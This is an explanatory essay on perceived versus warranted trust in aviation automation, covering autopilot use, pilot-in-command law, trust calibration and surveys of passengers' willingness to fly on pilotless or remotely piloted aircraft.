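# Perceived and real trust in automated systems, and why passengers want a pilot in command

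## What trust, reliability and pilot in command mean

People hand tasks to automated systems whose workings they cannot inspect, and their trust in a system often doesn't match how well it performs. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have written about this mismatch since the 1980s. In airline flying, for example, automated systems steer the aircraft for most of the journey, yet most passengers want a human pilot on board who makes the final decisions.

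Perceived trust is how much people feel they can rely on a system, regardless of its record. Real trust is trust that the system's reliability justifies, which researchers call warranted trust. Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. The conditions matter because an autopilot's success rate in smooth cruise does not reliably predict its success rate in a gusting crosswind.

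### Who does what on an ordinary flight

The autopilot flies the path or attitude (the pitch and bank of the aircraft) that the crew has selected. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route. According to Bender, Hayden and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, the autopilot handles flying tasks such as holding a heading and an altitude, while the flight management system handles navigation and the performance of the aircraft. The first gyroscopic autopilot, from 1912, already controlled heading and attitude.

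Pilots usually take off by hand. They may switch the autopilot on a few hundred feet up or much later, within the limits of the aircraft type and the airline's procedures. ATP Flight School quotes an airline pilot who typically hand-flies to about 5,000 feet on a clear day. Once on, the autopilot normally flies the rest of the climb, the cruise and the early descent. According to Fly Away Simulation, a flight-simulation site, practice varies on the approach, and a pilot usually lands the aircraft. Automatic landing needs suitable equipment on board and at the airport, and a crew and procedures to match.

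Pilots fly by hand for only a few minutes of most flights. Cranfield University's *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?* uses a year of data from a fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 mostly short flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On 95 per cent of them, the autopilot was off for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds, about a tenth of an average flight. The other flights included training flights, flights with a technical problem, and some on which the pilots perhaps wanted the practice. Rice and Winter's *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (2019) gives an average of three to six minutes of hand flying for larger aircraft. The percentage flown by hand depends on the length of the flight, since ten minutes is about 17 per cent of a one-hour flight and under 2 per cent of a ten-hour one.

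Measuring how long pilots handle the controls leaves out most of their work, though. They choose the route, altitude and speed, enter them, check that the equipment has accepted them and watch the result. They also talk to air traffic control, follow the weather and the fuel, and decide where to go if the destination closes. Bender and colleagues interviewed four flight instructors and seven pilots in training about this side of the job. The instructors teach a fixed order of priorities, "aviate, navigate, communicate, and automate", and have to correct students who believe they can sit back and relax when the automation is on. Six of the seven trainees said that when they have trouble with the automation, they disconnect it and fly by hand. Eleven people are too few to represent the profession, but the job they describe is supervision, in which the pilot delegates the steering, monitors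 it and can take it back.

### Trust and its grounds

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition of trust that researchers use most often, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Someone who could check every step, or who would lose nothing if the agent failed, doesn't need to trust it. A passenger at 35,000 feet can check almost nothing and could die if it fails. This definition describes perceived trust, which is the person's attitude and can be high or low regardless of how reliable the machine is.

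"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" divides the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, predictability and competence at the task. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A captain has all three kinds of information about an autopilot, from watching it hold altitude for years, training on its modes and reading what the manufacturer intends it for. But a passenger may know only that airliners seldom crash, and have some general faith in the airline.

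The difference affects whether trust lasts after a failure. Lee and See argue that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases but volatile when it has only one. A passenger who trusts a system only because of its clean record has little reason to trust it after a failure, while a pilot who understands the failure may be able to say whether it could happen on the next flight. Lee and See also cite Victor Riley's finding that pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

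Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's assessment of it. In the paper's example, a user sees a chatbot repeatedly produce excellent poetry and concludes that it is highly competent. The poems are evidence of the chatbot's skill at poetry, but not of its competence at other tasks.

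Writers disagree about what makes trust warranted. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of appropriate trust and many near-synonyms. On the looser view, trust is warranted if its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, repeat a stricter condition from earlier work by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, that the system's trustworthiness must *cause* the trust. Suppose a passenger trusts a very safe aircraft because the cabin smells new. The level of trust is right, but the passenger would trust an unsafe aircraft with a new cabin just as much. The stricter condition handles this case better because it counts such trust as unwarranted. It also fits what people ordinarily mean when they say that a system's reliability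 justifies somebody's trust.

Reliance is the act of letting a system do a task. Lee and See place it at the end of a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behaviour, so a pilot may trust the autopilot but not use it, because there is no time to set it up or because doing so takes too much effort. Pilots can also rely on the autopilot more than they trust it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes pilots who avoid flying by hand because they do not want to trigger alerts in flight-data monitoring, the software airlines use to review how crews have flown. Judging these pilots' trust by their time on autopilot would overestimate it. Passengers have even less choice, since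 they all rely on the autopilot, including those who distrust it and those who have never heard of it.

### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the terms the field uses for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

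False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designers who balance false alarms against missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and a warning light catches 99 per cent of such faults but also comes on wrongly on 1 per cent of healthy flights. Over 10,000 flights, crews will see about 100 false warnings and one true one. A pilot who learns to ignore the light will be right about 99 times in 100, but may lose the aircraft the other time. The pilot's distrust is a reasonable response to experience, even though the detector sounds accurate.

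Parasuraman and Riley add the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks were not automated. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so when a pilot relies on a system too much or too little, the designer's decisions may be part of the cause.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability justifies, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) is trusting it less. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but trust alone doesn't determine whether a person relies on a system.

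A user's trust should match a system's reliability in each kind of situation as well as overall. In a hypothetical example, a system succeeds in 98 per cent of routine cases and 82 per cent of unusual ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so its overall success rate is 90 per cent. A user who trusts it at 90 per cent everywhere is eight percentage points too wary in the routine cases and eight points too confident in the unusual ones. This user will waste effort checking routine work and miss too many errors in the unusual cases.

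Lee and See use "specificity" to describe how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system and to changes over time. Trust has high functional specificity when it matches the capabilities of individual functions and modes, and high temporal specificity when it changes as those capabilities change from moment to moment. They distinguish specificity from resolution, which is how much trust changes with capability. A pilot who trusts a bad autopilot only slightly less than a good one has trust with poor resolution.

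The example is more like flying if unusual cases are one in 100 instead of one in two. The overall success rate is then 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 82, or 97.84 per cent. A user who learns from experience will come to expect a success rate of about 98 per cent, which is almost exactly right for routine cases but about 16 points too high for unusual ones. A long run of good flights can therefore lead people to trust the automation too much in situations they have rarely experienced. An airline's safety record also does not establish how reliable the autopilot is by itself, because crews correct some failures before they do any harm.

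Calibration also assumes that someone can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. Benk and Sokol argue that this is possible for well-defined problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, but not for problems where the goals themselves are unsettled. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. A decision tool correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but the decision still went badly. Holding an altitude is a well-defined task. Choosing between two airports with a sick passenger, little spare fuel and a storm on the way is much less well defined, and well-calibrated trust in the flight computer would not settle it.

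### How researchers measure trust

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire dates from 2000 and has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Its creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then complete the questionnaire, and the answers fitted two separate factors better than one. Low trust and active distrust may therefore be different things. Somebody might admire an autopilot's precision and also fear what it would do in a storm, and a single average score would hide that conflict.

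Researchers can instead observe reliance, meaning whether people check a system's recommendation, act on it, or look for other options. This avoids the gap between what people say and what they do, but behaviour has many causes besides trust. Scharowski and colleagues hold that studies of this kind do not measure trust at all.

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues measured both trust and behaviour in the same people in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. At NASA's Ames Research Center, twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to divert several aircraft under time pressure, using a program that recommended an airport and runway. The program gave the recommendation alone, added its probability of success, or added both the probability and the reasoning behind them. The pilots' rated trust rose with the amount of explanation. They checked the underlying airport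 information or approach charts in 28 to 44 per cent of cases when they had the probability, compared with 62 to 65 per cent when they did not. But the share of recommendations they carried out did not rise significantly.

Sadler and colleagues state in their summary that agreement increased with transparency, but their statistical test does not support this. It does not rule out an effect either, because there were only twelve pilots and they followed the program in 73 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the condition, which left little room for an increase. The pilots' searches for alternatives are more informative. When the best available diversion was still dangerous, they looked at other options about three times in four, however much the program explained. They seemed to believe its estimate of the danger without believing that it had found the best way out, and a single rating of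 "trust in the program" would not show that difference.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information helped users calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Trust is harder to study in passengers. Researchers can ask people whether they would board an airliner without a pilot, but they cannot observe whether people actually do, because no airline sells such a flight. The answers are evidence of attitudes or intentions that people have never had to act on.

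### The pilot in command

The pilot in command, normally the captain on an airliner, has final legal authority over a flight and responsibility for its safety. The international rules are in *Rules of the Air* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Under these rules, the airline designates one pilot as "in command and charged with the safe conduct of a flight". Before departure, that pilot must study the weather, the fuel requirements and an alternative plan. In the air, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for operating it according to the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", but may depart from the rules where safety makes this absolutely necessary. British law uses the same wording on responsibility, in the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) document *SERA.2010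 Responsibilities*.

The American rule, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is shorter. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* says that this pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. For example, a captain with smoke in the cabin can turn and descend without waiting for the clearance normally required from a controller. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration may afterwards require a written report. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares this authority to that of captains in the days of sail, and adds that the pilot cannot shift responsibility to someone else if something goes wrong.

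A captain can leave the flying to the other pilot or the autopilot for hours and still be in command. Under ICAO rules, the pilot in command remains responsible for taking the action that will best avert a collision, even when collision-avoidance equipment issues an instruction to climb or descend. The roughly seven minutes of hand flying in the Cranfield data therefore measure only manual control, while command lasts for the whole flight. So a passenger who wants a pilot in command isn't necessarily asking for more hand flying.

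The law gives a pilot the authority to overrule a system, but the pilot also needs time, information and skill to do it well.

Airliners must also carry a second pilot. *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019) quotes the American rule, section 121.385, which sets a minimum of two pilots and requires the airline to designate one as pilot in command and the other as second in command. The paper summarises European rules as also requiring at least two flight crew on commercial aircraft that have turbine engines or pressurised cabins, or that fly under instrument rules. The second pilot can fly the aircraft, check the first pilot's work and object to a decision, but one person keeps the final authority. Proposals to have one pilot fly part of the cruise while the other rests would separate command from control much further, since the pilot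 in command might be the one asleep.

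## Passengers asked to fly without a pilot on board

Since at least 2003, researchers and companies have asked people whether they would board an airliner without a pilot. In most of these surveys, more people leaned against the idea than towards it. The share in favour ranged from about one in ten to seven in ten, and much of that variation comes from differences in the people surveyed and the scenarios they were asked to imagine.

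### Who says yes, and under what conditions

The best-known survey is by the Swiss bank UBS, which questioned 7,940 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia in April and May 2017. *Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?* (Vance, Bird and Tiffin, 2019) reports that 54 per cent said they were very or somewhat unlikely to take a pilotless flight, and 17 per cent very or somewhat likely. The 1,507 Americans were more open to it, with 50 per cent unlikely and 27 per cent likely. Half of all respondents said they would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper.

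In *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft*, Nusca (2017) reports UBS's estimate that pilotless aircraft could save airlines up to $35 billion a year, including $31 billion in the cost of highly skilled staff. Nusca also writes that 54 per cent of passengers "refuse to board", which is stronger than what they told UBS, because some said only that they were somewhat unlikely to fly in such an aircraft.

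American surveys from the following year produced conflicting results. In one, described in Undark's *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots*, Stephen Rice and Scott Winter of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found that just under 30 per cent of American consumers were willing to fly on an autonomous airliner and about 60 per cent were unwilling. Those who were willing tended to know something about automation and to think the flight would be fun.

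Vance and colleagues found people more willing to fly without a pilot. In 2018 they recruited 1,021 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They asked how likely people were, "in the foreseeable future", to travel on "an unmanned, autonomous, passenger airliner", on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The average answer was 48 per cent, and 53 per cent of people answered above 50. About two-thirds of the sample was under 36, which probably raised these figures, since UBS also found younger people more willing.

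Vance and colleagues give a third figure, 36.9 per cent, which they think may be more credible than the other two. It comes from a Bayesian update, which revises earlier results with new ones. Here that amounts to adding up the willing people in three surveys: 21 of 200 in 2003, 433 of 1,478 in 2013 and 542 of 1,021 in 2018, or 996 of 2,699 in total. If attitudes changed over those fifteen years, this average of old and new opinions is a poor estimate of what people thought in 2018.

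They also fitted a curve to seven American surveys and extended it to project that willingness to fly without a pilot would reach 50 per cent in about 2030. But the surveys sampled different groups. The 2003 respondents were people in the aerospace industry and international travellers at Los Angeles airport, the 2011 respondents were aircraft traders and university staff, and the 2018 respondents included the Mechanical Turk workers. The curve may reflect changes in who was surveyed as much as changes in opinion.

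The wording of the question can matter more than the sample. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a study from Kingston University London, surveyed 312 passengers online, of whom 93 per cent were between 18 and 34 and two-thirds were men. When asked whether they would board a pilotless aircraft, 23 per cent said they definitely or probably would, and 61 per cent said they were unlikely or very unlikely to. But when asked whether they would consider it if such aircraft had a better safety record than aircraft flown by people, 78 per cent said they were likely (47 per cent) or highly likely (31 per cent) to.

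So most of the reluctant passengers objected because they doubted that an aircraft without a pilot would be as safe, not because they insisted on a pilot in all circumstances. On present evidence, that doubt is reasonable. According to the Kingston paper, the airline standard is about one failure in a billion flight hours, and pilotless systems have yet to meet it. Their doubt hardly counts as undertrust, since pilotless airliners have no record of carrying passengers that could justify trust. The roughly 19 per cent who remained unlikely to fly even with the better record would be a clearer case of undertrust, although some of them may not have believed in that record.

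The same study surveyed 15 professional pilots. Fourteen agreed that automation has made flying safer, twelve opposed removing pilots from the cockpit entirely, and one thought a pilotless aircraft could match human decisions in an emergency. One pilot wrote that taking the pilot away "removes the conscience of the flight". About 70 per cent saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to their jobs, so they have a personal stake in the question as well as expertise.

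Sponsors' interests affect the passenger surveys too. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, surveyed 1,109 Americans in 2018 and reported that 81 per cent opposed removing pilots from cockpits. A year later the engineering software company Ansys, whose customers include developers of autonomous vehicles, reported nearly the opposite. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) describes an online survey of 22,041 adults across eleven markets, including China, India, Japan and much of western Europe. Seventy per cent were ready to fly in an autonomous plane in their lifetime, and 58 per cent within ten years (Ansys, 2019). "In their lifetime" lets a 25-year-old imagine an aircraft with decades of service behind it, whereas UBS asked about a pilotless flight without suggesting a delay. Willingness to fly also differed greatly between countries, with 97 per cent willing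 in China and 46 per cent in Britain (Innovation Origins, *ANSYS survey part 2*, 2019).

Support for self-flying airliners rises sharply when a pilot is on board. Vance and colleagues describe a 2011 survey by Tam, whose 158 respondents were mostly older, experienced travellers. Only about 13 per cent supported a passenger aircraft that was fully automated or controlled from the ground, but about 78 per cent supported a fully autonomous airliner with a backup pilot on board. Most respondents were therefore willing to accept the automation as long as somebody on board could take over.

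Passengers find one pilot less reassuring than two. Stewart and Harris first held focus groups with 18 people, of whom nine would fly on an airliner with a single pilot, six would not and three were unsure. They then asked 117 people in Britain whether they would be willing to take a short-haul flight with only one pilot. Of the 109 who gave complete answers, 50 were willing, 53 were not and six were in between. People in the focus groups worried that a lone pilot might have a heart attack, get tired or make a mistake that nobody else would catch. Many of them were more anxious about long flights, so by asking only about short-haul flights, the survey may have overstated support for single-pilot flying. Proposals to let one pilot rest during the cruise are for long flights, which the survey did not cover.

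Stewart and Harris could predict 86 per cent of the answers from three measures: concern about the pilot's condition, trust in the technology, and price and airline reputation. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the measures themselves reflect willingness to fly to a considerable extent. Many of the statements behind them contain the words "I would be willing to fly", for example if the airline could guarantee that the pilot was rested, or if the fare were 50 per cent lower.

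Money.ro, a Romanian news site, reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was preparing a large public survey on AI in aviation for 2026. Its five scenarios are automatic drone landings, planning air traffic before flights, predicting maintenance needs, aircraft that taxi themselves between runway and terminal, and airport planning such as allocating gates. None is a passenger flight without a pilot, so even a very favourable result would be weak evidence that passengers would accept one. In an earlier EASA survey on the ethics of AI, 66.7 per cent of respondents rejected at least one scenario, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

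### How much flying passengers think pilots do

People who answer these surveys often misjudge how much of an ordinary flight is automated. Ansys asked its respondents how much of their last flight had been automated. Innovation Origins reports that 23 per cent thought no more than a quarter, 30 per cent between a quarter and a half, and 28 per cent between a half and three-quarters. Only 7 per cent chose the top band, 76 to 100 per cent.

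In the Airbus data from Cranfield University, pilots flew by hand for only four minutes on nearly 80 per cent of flights, so the autopilot was on for about 94 per cent of an average-length flight. The top band in the Ansys survey is therefore correct for most flights, but more than half of respondents thought the autopilot was on for 50 per cent of a flight or less.

Ansys then told people that a pilot had probably controlled only the first and last ten minutes of their most recent flight and that the rest was autonomous. Afterwards, 36 per cent said they would feel much safer about autonomous aircraft, and another 31 per cent said they felt safer. Rice and Winter believe that lack of knowledge is a critical factor and that people would feel better about automated flying if they knew more about its benefits.

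The Ansys explanation corrects one mistake but encourages another by calling most of the flight "autonomous", which leaves out the crew who supervise the autopilot and make the decisions. A passenger who concludes that aircraft already fly themselves, and that removing the pilots would change little, has become more confident because of a false premise. Some of the 36 per cent may have trusted the autopilot too little before the explanation and a pilotless aircraft too much after it.

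Information has not always persuaded people. Vance and colleagues describe two surveys that MacSween-George published in 2003. In one, half of 120 people first read a short paragraph about human error and the reduced risk of hijacking. Of those who read it, 17 per cent would fly on an automated aircraft at half the usual fare, compared with 12 per cent of the others, but the readers were slightly less willing to take one for business or pleasure. In the other survey, four groups of 50 travellers read different introductions. The share who would fly was 6 per cent after minimal information, 8 per cent after statistics, 16 per cent after an emotional appeal about safety and 12 per cent after both. The groups were so small that the apparent advantage of the emotional appeal over statistics is a difference of four travellers.

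Passengers may also dislike the autopilot once they notice it. In two online studies with 2,431 participants in total, Wynns (2024) found that airline passengers felt less safe when the autopilot was in use, but felt safer if the pilot and autopilot were described as a team.

### NASA's air-taxi experiment

Most surveys compare a cockpit with pilots to one without. In *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, NASA researchers Chancey and Politowicz (2020) tested some of the arrangements in between. They recruited 200 Americans, with an average age of 40, through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read a description of an affordable electric air taxi that would carry two to six passengers 10 to 70 miles, with hundreds of aircraft over a single city.

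Chancey and Politowicz randomly assigned about 40 people to each of five versions of the description, which differed only in who was in charge. With each version, the human was further from the aircraft and less involved in flying it. Participants then rated, on sliders from 1 to 100, their trust in the automation, their trust in the pilot or operator, the risk, and their intention to use the service.

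| Who is in charge | Intention to use | Trust in the pilot or operator | Trust in the automation | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot on board, entirely responsible for flying | 55.6 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 44.6 |
| A pilot on the ground, entirely responsible for flying one aircraft | 46.7 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| A pilot on the ground, mostly responsible for one aircraft, with help from automation | 56.6 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 43.2 |
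| An operator on the ground who monitors many automated aircraft and can take control of one | 53.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 51.1 |
| A manager on the ground who only sends updates to many self-flying aircraft | 48.7 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 53.8 |

Intention to fly dropped by 8.9 points when the pilot moved to the ground, returned to its starting level when automation began to help that pilot, and then declined again, so it did not fall steadily with distance. These changes may mean very little, because each average has a standard error of 5.4 points, which gives a difference between two groups a margin of error of about 15 points either way. On these numbers alone, moving the pilot to the ground might have lowered intention by as much as 24 points or raised it by as much as six.

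Chancey and Politowicz get their main result from a mediation analysis, which splits the difference between two groups into a part accounted for by a third measure, here trust in the pilot, and a part that isn't. Participants trusted the pilot on the ground 10.3 points less than the pilot on board, and each additional point of trust went with about 1.3 more points of intention to fly. Multiplying these two numbers gives the part accounted for by trust, a drop of 13.15 points in intention to fly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 24 points.

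Trust could account for a drop of 13.15 points, more than the whole gap of 8.9, because the remaining part of the gap had the opposite sign. Among people with equal trust in their pilot, those with the remote pilot were about four points *more* willing to fly, although this figure is too uncertain to tell apart from zero.

Chancey and Politowicz randomly assigned where the pilot sat, but they couldn't assign how much participants trusted the pilot. People who like the idea of air taxis may give high ratings to both the pilot and their own intention to fly, which would inflate the 1.3. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people trust a remote pilot less, but weaker evidence that this lower trust would keep them from flying.

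Chancey and Politowicz also divided trust into the three kinds that Lee and See describe. Trust in the pilot's purpose accounted for 6.9 points of the drop with the remote pilot, and trust in the pilot's process, meaning how the pilot does the job, accounted for 4.0 points. For the operator who monitors many aircraft, only trust in process contributed to the drop, accounting for 3.7 points. The paper's discussion attributes this last result to purpose, but its results and table of coefficients, which are more reliable, both attribute it to process.

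Chancey and Politowicz tested 32 such indirect effects across all comparisons and kinds of trust. Five were statistically significant, where one or two would be expected by chance. Four of the five involve the pilot on the ground with sole responsibility, so the finding about that arrangement is the most solid. The researchers call for replication and warn that most people may find a service like this hard to imagine from a written description.

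The version with a remote pilot scored low even though it involves no more automation than the first, since a human flies the aircraft in both. If people objected mainly to automation, the aircraft that fly themselves should have scored clearly worst, and they did not.

### Why a person on board might matter

Passengers might want a pilot on board for several reasons. The pilot will die too if the aircraft crashes, can take responsibility, can exercise judgement when something unexpected happens, and can speak to the cabin. All of these are true of a pilot on board, so surveys like Tam's cannot separate them. Asking about a remote pilot would help isolate the first reason, because someone on the ground can still take the blame, make decisions and talk to passengers, but will survive the crash.

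People seem to value a remote pilot much less than one on board. In a 2014 study that Rice and Winter describe in Undark, participants were much more willing to fly with a human in the cockpit, and quite unwilling to fly with a remote pilot or with no human pilot at all. Together with the NASA result, this suggests that having someone to blame or to make decisions is not enough to reassure passengers if that person is not on the plane.

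#### Shared fate

The obvious candidate explanation is shared fate, the reassurance that a pilot on board will die too if the aircraft crashes. Passengers cannot watch the pilot work or judge whether a decision was sound, but they can be fairly sure that the pilot wants to get home and will therefore take care even when nobody is checking. A remote pilot may be just as conscientious, but passengers have to rely on training, pay and professional pride to ensure that. The NASA figures partly fit this account, since the largest part of the drop with the remote pilot was mediated by trust in the pilot's purpose.

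The journalist Philip Ross has objected that most trades do not require professionals to share their customers' risks. The Dish's *This Is Your Cockpit Speaking …* quotes his examples: restaurants do not employ food tasters to reassure customers, and defence lawyers who lose a case do not go to prison with their clients. Ross concludes that professionals usually need only show competence, and that automatic pilots, such as those that land F-18 fighters, are now quite competent.

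The examples show that people can trust a service without shared fate, but shared fate may still make a difference where it exists. A bad meal rarely kills anyone, and a diner can stop eating. A client can dismiss a lawyer halfway through a case, but an airline passenger cannot leave after take-off. It makes sense to care more about a professional's motives when the stakes are high and leaving is impossible.

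Ross's point about competence is stronger. Shared fate gives a pilot a reason to be careful but no extra skill, and a frightened pilot may perform worse than a calm one on the ground. The shared-fate argument also assumes that the pilot wants to live, which was not true of the co-pilot who deliberately crashed Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015. People in all four of Stewart and Harris's focus groups brought up that crash, but they did not conclude that they would prefer an empty cockpit, and some wanted a second pilot as protection against the first.

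Passengers may instead be wary of remote pilots because they depend on a radio link. A participant in Stewart and Harris's focus groups said that "Wi-Fi fails all the time", and others worried about hacking. If the link fails, nobody is flying an aircraft that relies entirely on a pilot on the ground. This could explain why NASA's participants were more willing to fly when automation supported the remote pilot. Shared fate does not explain that result, since nobody on the ground shares the passengers' fate in any of the four remote versions. The radio link explanation remains a guess because the averages are so uncertain. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by describing a link that never fails, or by putting a pilot on board who has no access to the controls.

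#### Someone to hold responsible

The law makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* points out that without one, responsibility would spread among designers, operators and regulators. Passengers might reasonably worry that each would blame the others, which would weaken everyone's incentive to take care.

*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 988 British adults on how they assign blame in air traffic control. Each participant read about one of three arrangements: a human controller using AI as a tool to analyse information, an AI acting as a trainee under a human supervisor, or an AI managing everything without human intervention. Participants then rated the human and the AI from 1 to 10, and did the same for driving.

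Participants trusted the human controller more in every arrangement, by about 2.5 points on average. In driving, the gap was 1.8 points. They also blamed the AI more than the human for a failure when the AI was a tool or a manager. When the AI was a trainee, they put more blame on the human supervisor, who had failed to step in.

People can therefore blame a machine, and they did so even when the AI was only a tool and a human had made the decision by relying on its miscalculation. This means passengers don't need a pilot just to have something to blame. But blaming an AI system doesn't make anybody answerable, because the system cannot lose its licence, explain itself to a court or compensate a family. The study did not measure whether people cared about this. The supervisor result does show that people expect a human with authority over a machine to use that authority.

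The case that responsibility explains passengers' choices is weaker. A pilot on the ground can be held responsible at least as easily as one on board, and more easily after a fatal crash, yet people prefer the pilot on board. People may want responsibility from the aviation system as a whole, but that may have little influence on which aircraft they would board.

Mei and colleagues also asked about trust after somebody had fixed the cause of the failure. Where AI was only a tool, trust in the human controller fell from about 8.8 to 7.3, and trust in the AI from about 6.3 to 5.0. Trust in the human therefore fell slightly more, although the paper's discussion states the opposite. People still trusted the human after a failure more than they had trusted the AI before one. Much of the human's advantage seems to exist before either has done anything, so a single mistake doesn't remove it.

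#### Judgement in events nobody foresaw

When passengers give their own reasons, they mostly talk about emergencies. In the Ansys survey, 57 per cent were concerned about how an autopilot would respond to conditions such as bad weather and turbulence, and 65 per cent about a failure of the technology, but Ansys reports that 71 per cent had no fears about take-off and 76 per cent were unconcerned about landing. More than half of the Kingston passengers said they worried about emergency decisions. One of Stewart and Harris's participants said that *Sully*, the film about an airliner that landed on the Hudson River after losing both engines, had taught them how important it is for people to be able to override things.

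This concern is reasonable in principle. Designers can test an automated system only against situations they have thought of, while a pilot may be able to improvise in others. We would need flight records, rather than passengers' opinions, to tell whether pilots do this often enough to make up for their own errors. Passengers are also likely to overestimate how often pilots do this, because films are made about heroic captains and not about faults that the automation corrects.

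Mei and colleagues' data allow a rough check on whether people think humans are especially good at handling the unexpected. In a separate sample, 301 people rated human and AI controllers on capability, honesty, cooperativeness and robustness, which the researchers define as keeping errors down in exceptional or unforeseen conditions. The human scored 1.7 points higher than the AI on both capability and honesty and 1.4 points higher on robustness, with no clear difference in cooperativeness. If people preferred humans mainly for handling unforeseen events, robustness should show the widest gap, and it didn't. People seem to think that human controllers are better at the job generally. They may still mention emergencies because that is when the difference would matter most.

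Distance may impair a remote pilot's judgement. Someone on the ground cannot smell smoke or feel a vibration, and someone who monitors many aircraft may notice a problem late. This may be why the NASA participants gave low ratings to the process by which remote pilots and operators do their work. Some people in Stewart and Harris's groups, however, found the idea of a pilot on the ground reassuring, provided that this person could override the whole system.

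#### A person who speaks to the cabin

Passengers rarely see the pilots during a flight, but they hear them. When a pilot calmly tells them about turbulence, they know that someone has noticed it and considers it normal.

An experiment with 40 people in a simulated air taxi tested whether a remote operator could provide the same comfort. Everyone took one flight with no display in the cabin, then a second with one of four displays: written information, a voice, a video of a professionally dressed remote pilot, or a video of a casually dressed one. Those who saw the professionally dressed pilot trusted the aircraft and the display significantly more, and were more aware of what was happening in flight. Participants, particularly those who are usually slow to adopt new technology, also tended to prefer an operator they could see or hear.

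Nobody in that cabin shared the passengers' fate, so reassurance evidently doesn't depend entirely on someone doing so. With only about ten people for each display, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and people in a simulator know they cannot crash. The result is also awkward for anyone who wants trust to be warranted. Better awareness of the flight is a real benefit, but a smart uniform is no evidence of how reliable the aircraft is, and an operator with a poor safety record could buy the same one.

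On the whole, the evidence suggests that two preferences together explain why people would refuse to board. They prefer a human to a machine before they know anything about either, and they prefer that human to be on the aircraft. Shared fate is a plausible reason for the second preference, but so is doubt about the link to the ground, and no experiment described here separates the two. The need for someone to hold responsible is the least convincing explanation for the refusal, although it may be a good reason to keep a pilot in command.

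### Why the answers may not predict bookings

Chancey and Politowicz rely on psychological research which found that people's intentions to use a technology predict whether they later use it. But much of that research concerned workplace software that people could try for themselves. Passengers can already board driverless trains and taxis, but nobody can try a pilotless airliner, and an intention about something so unfamiliar can change within minutes.

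Vance and colleagues' survey asked participants how willing they were to fly without a pilot on board, then asked again after each had read one of nine short accounts of a future airline. Some noticed their willingness changing. One commented, "Felt braver at beginning of survey than after reading short article". Another favoured the idea at first, then thought of the many things that could go wrong. Average willingness nevertheless rose from 48 to 52 per cent.

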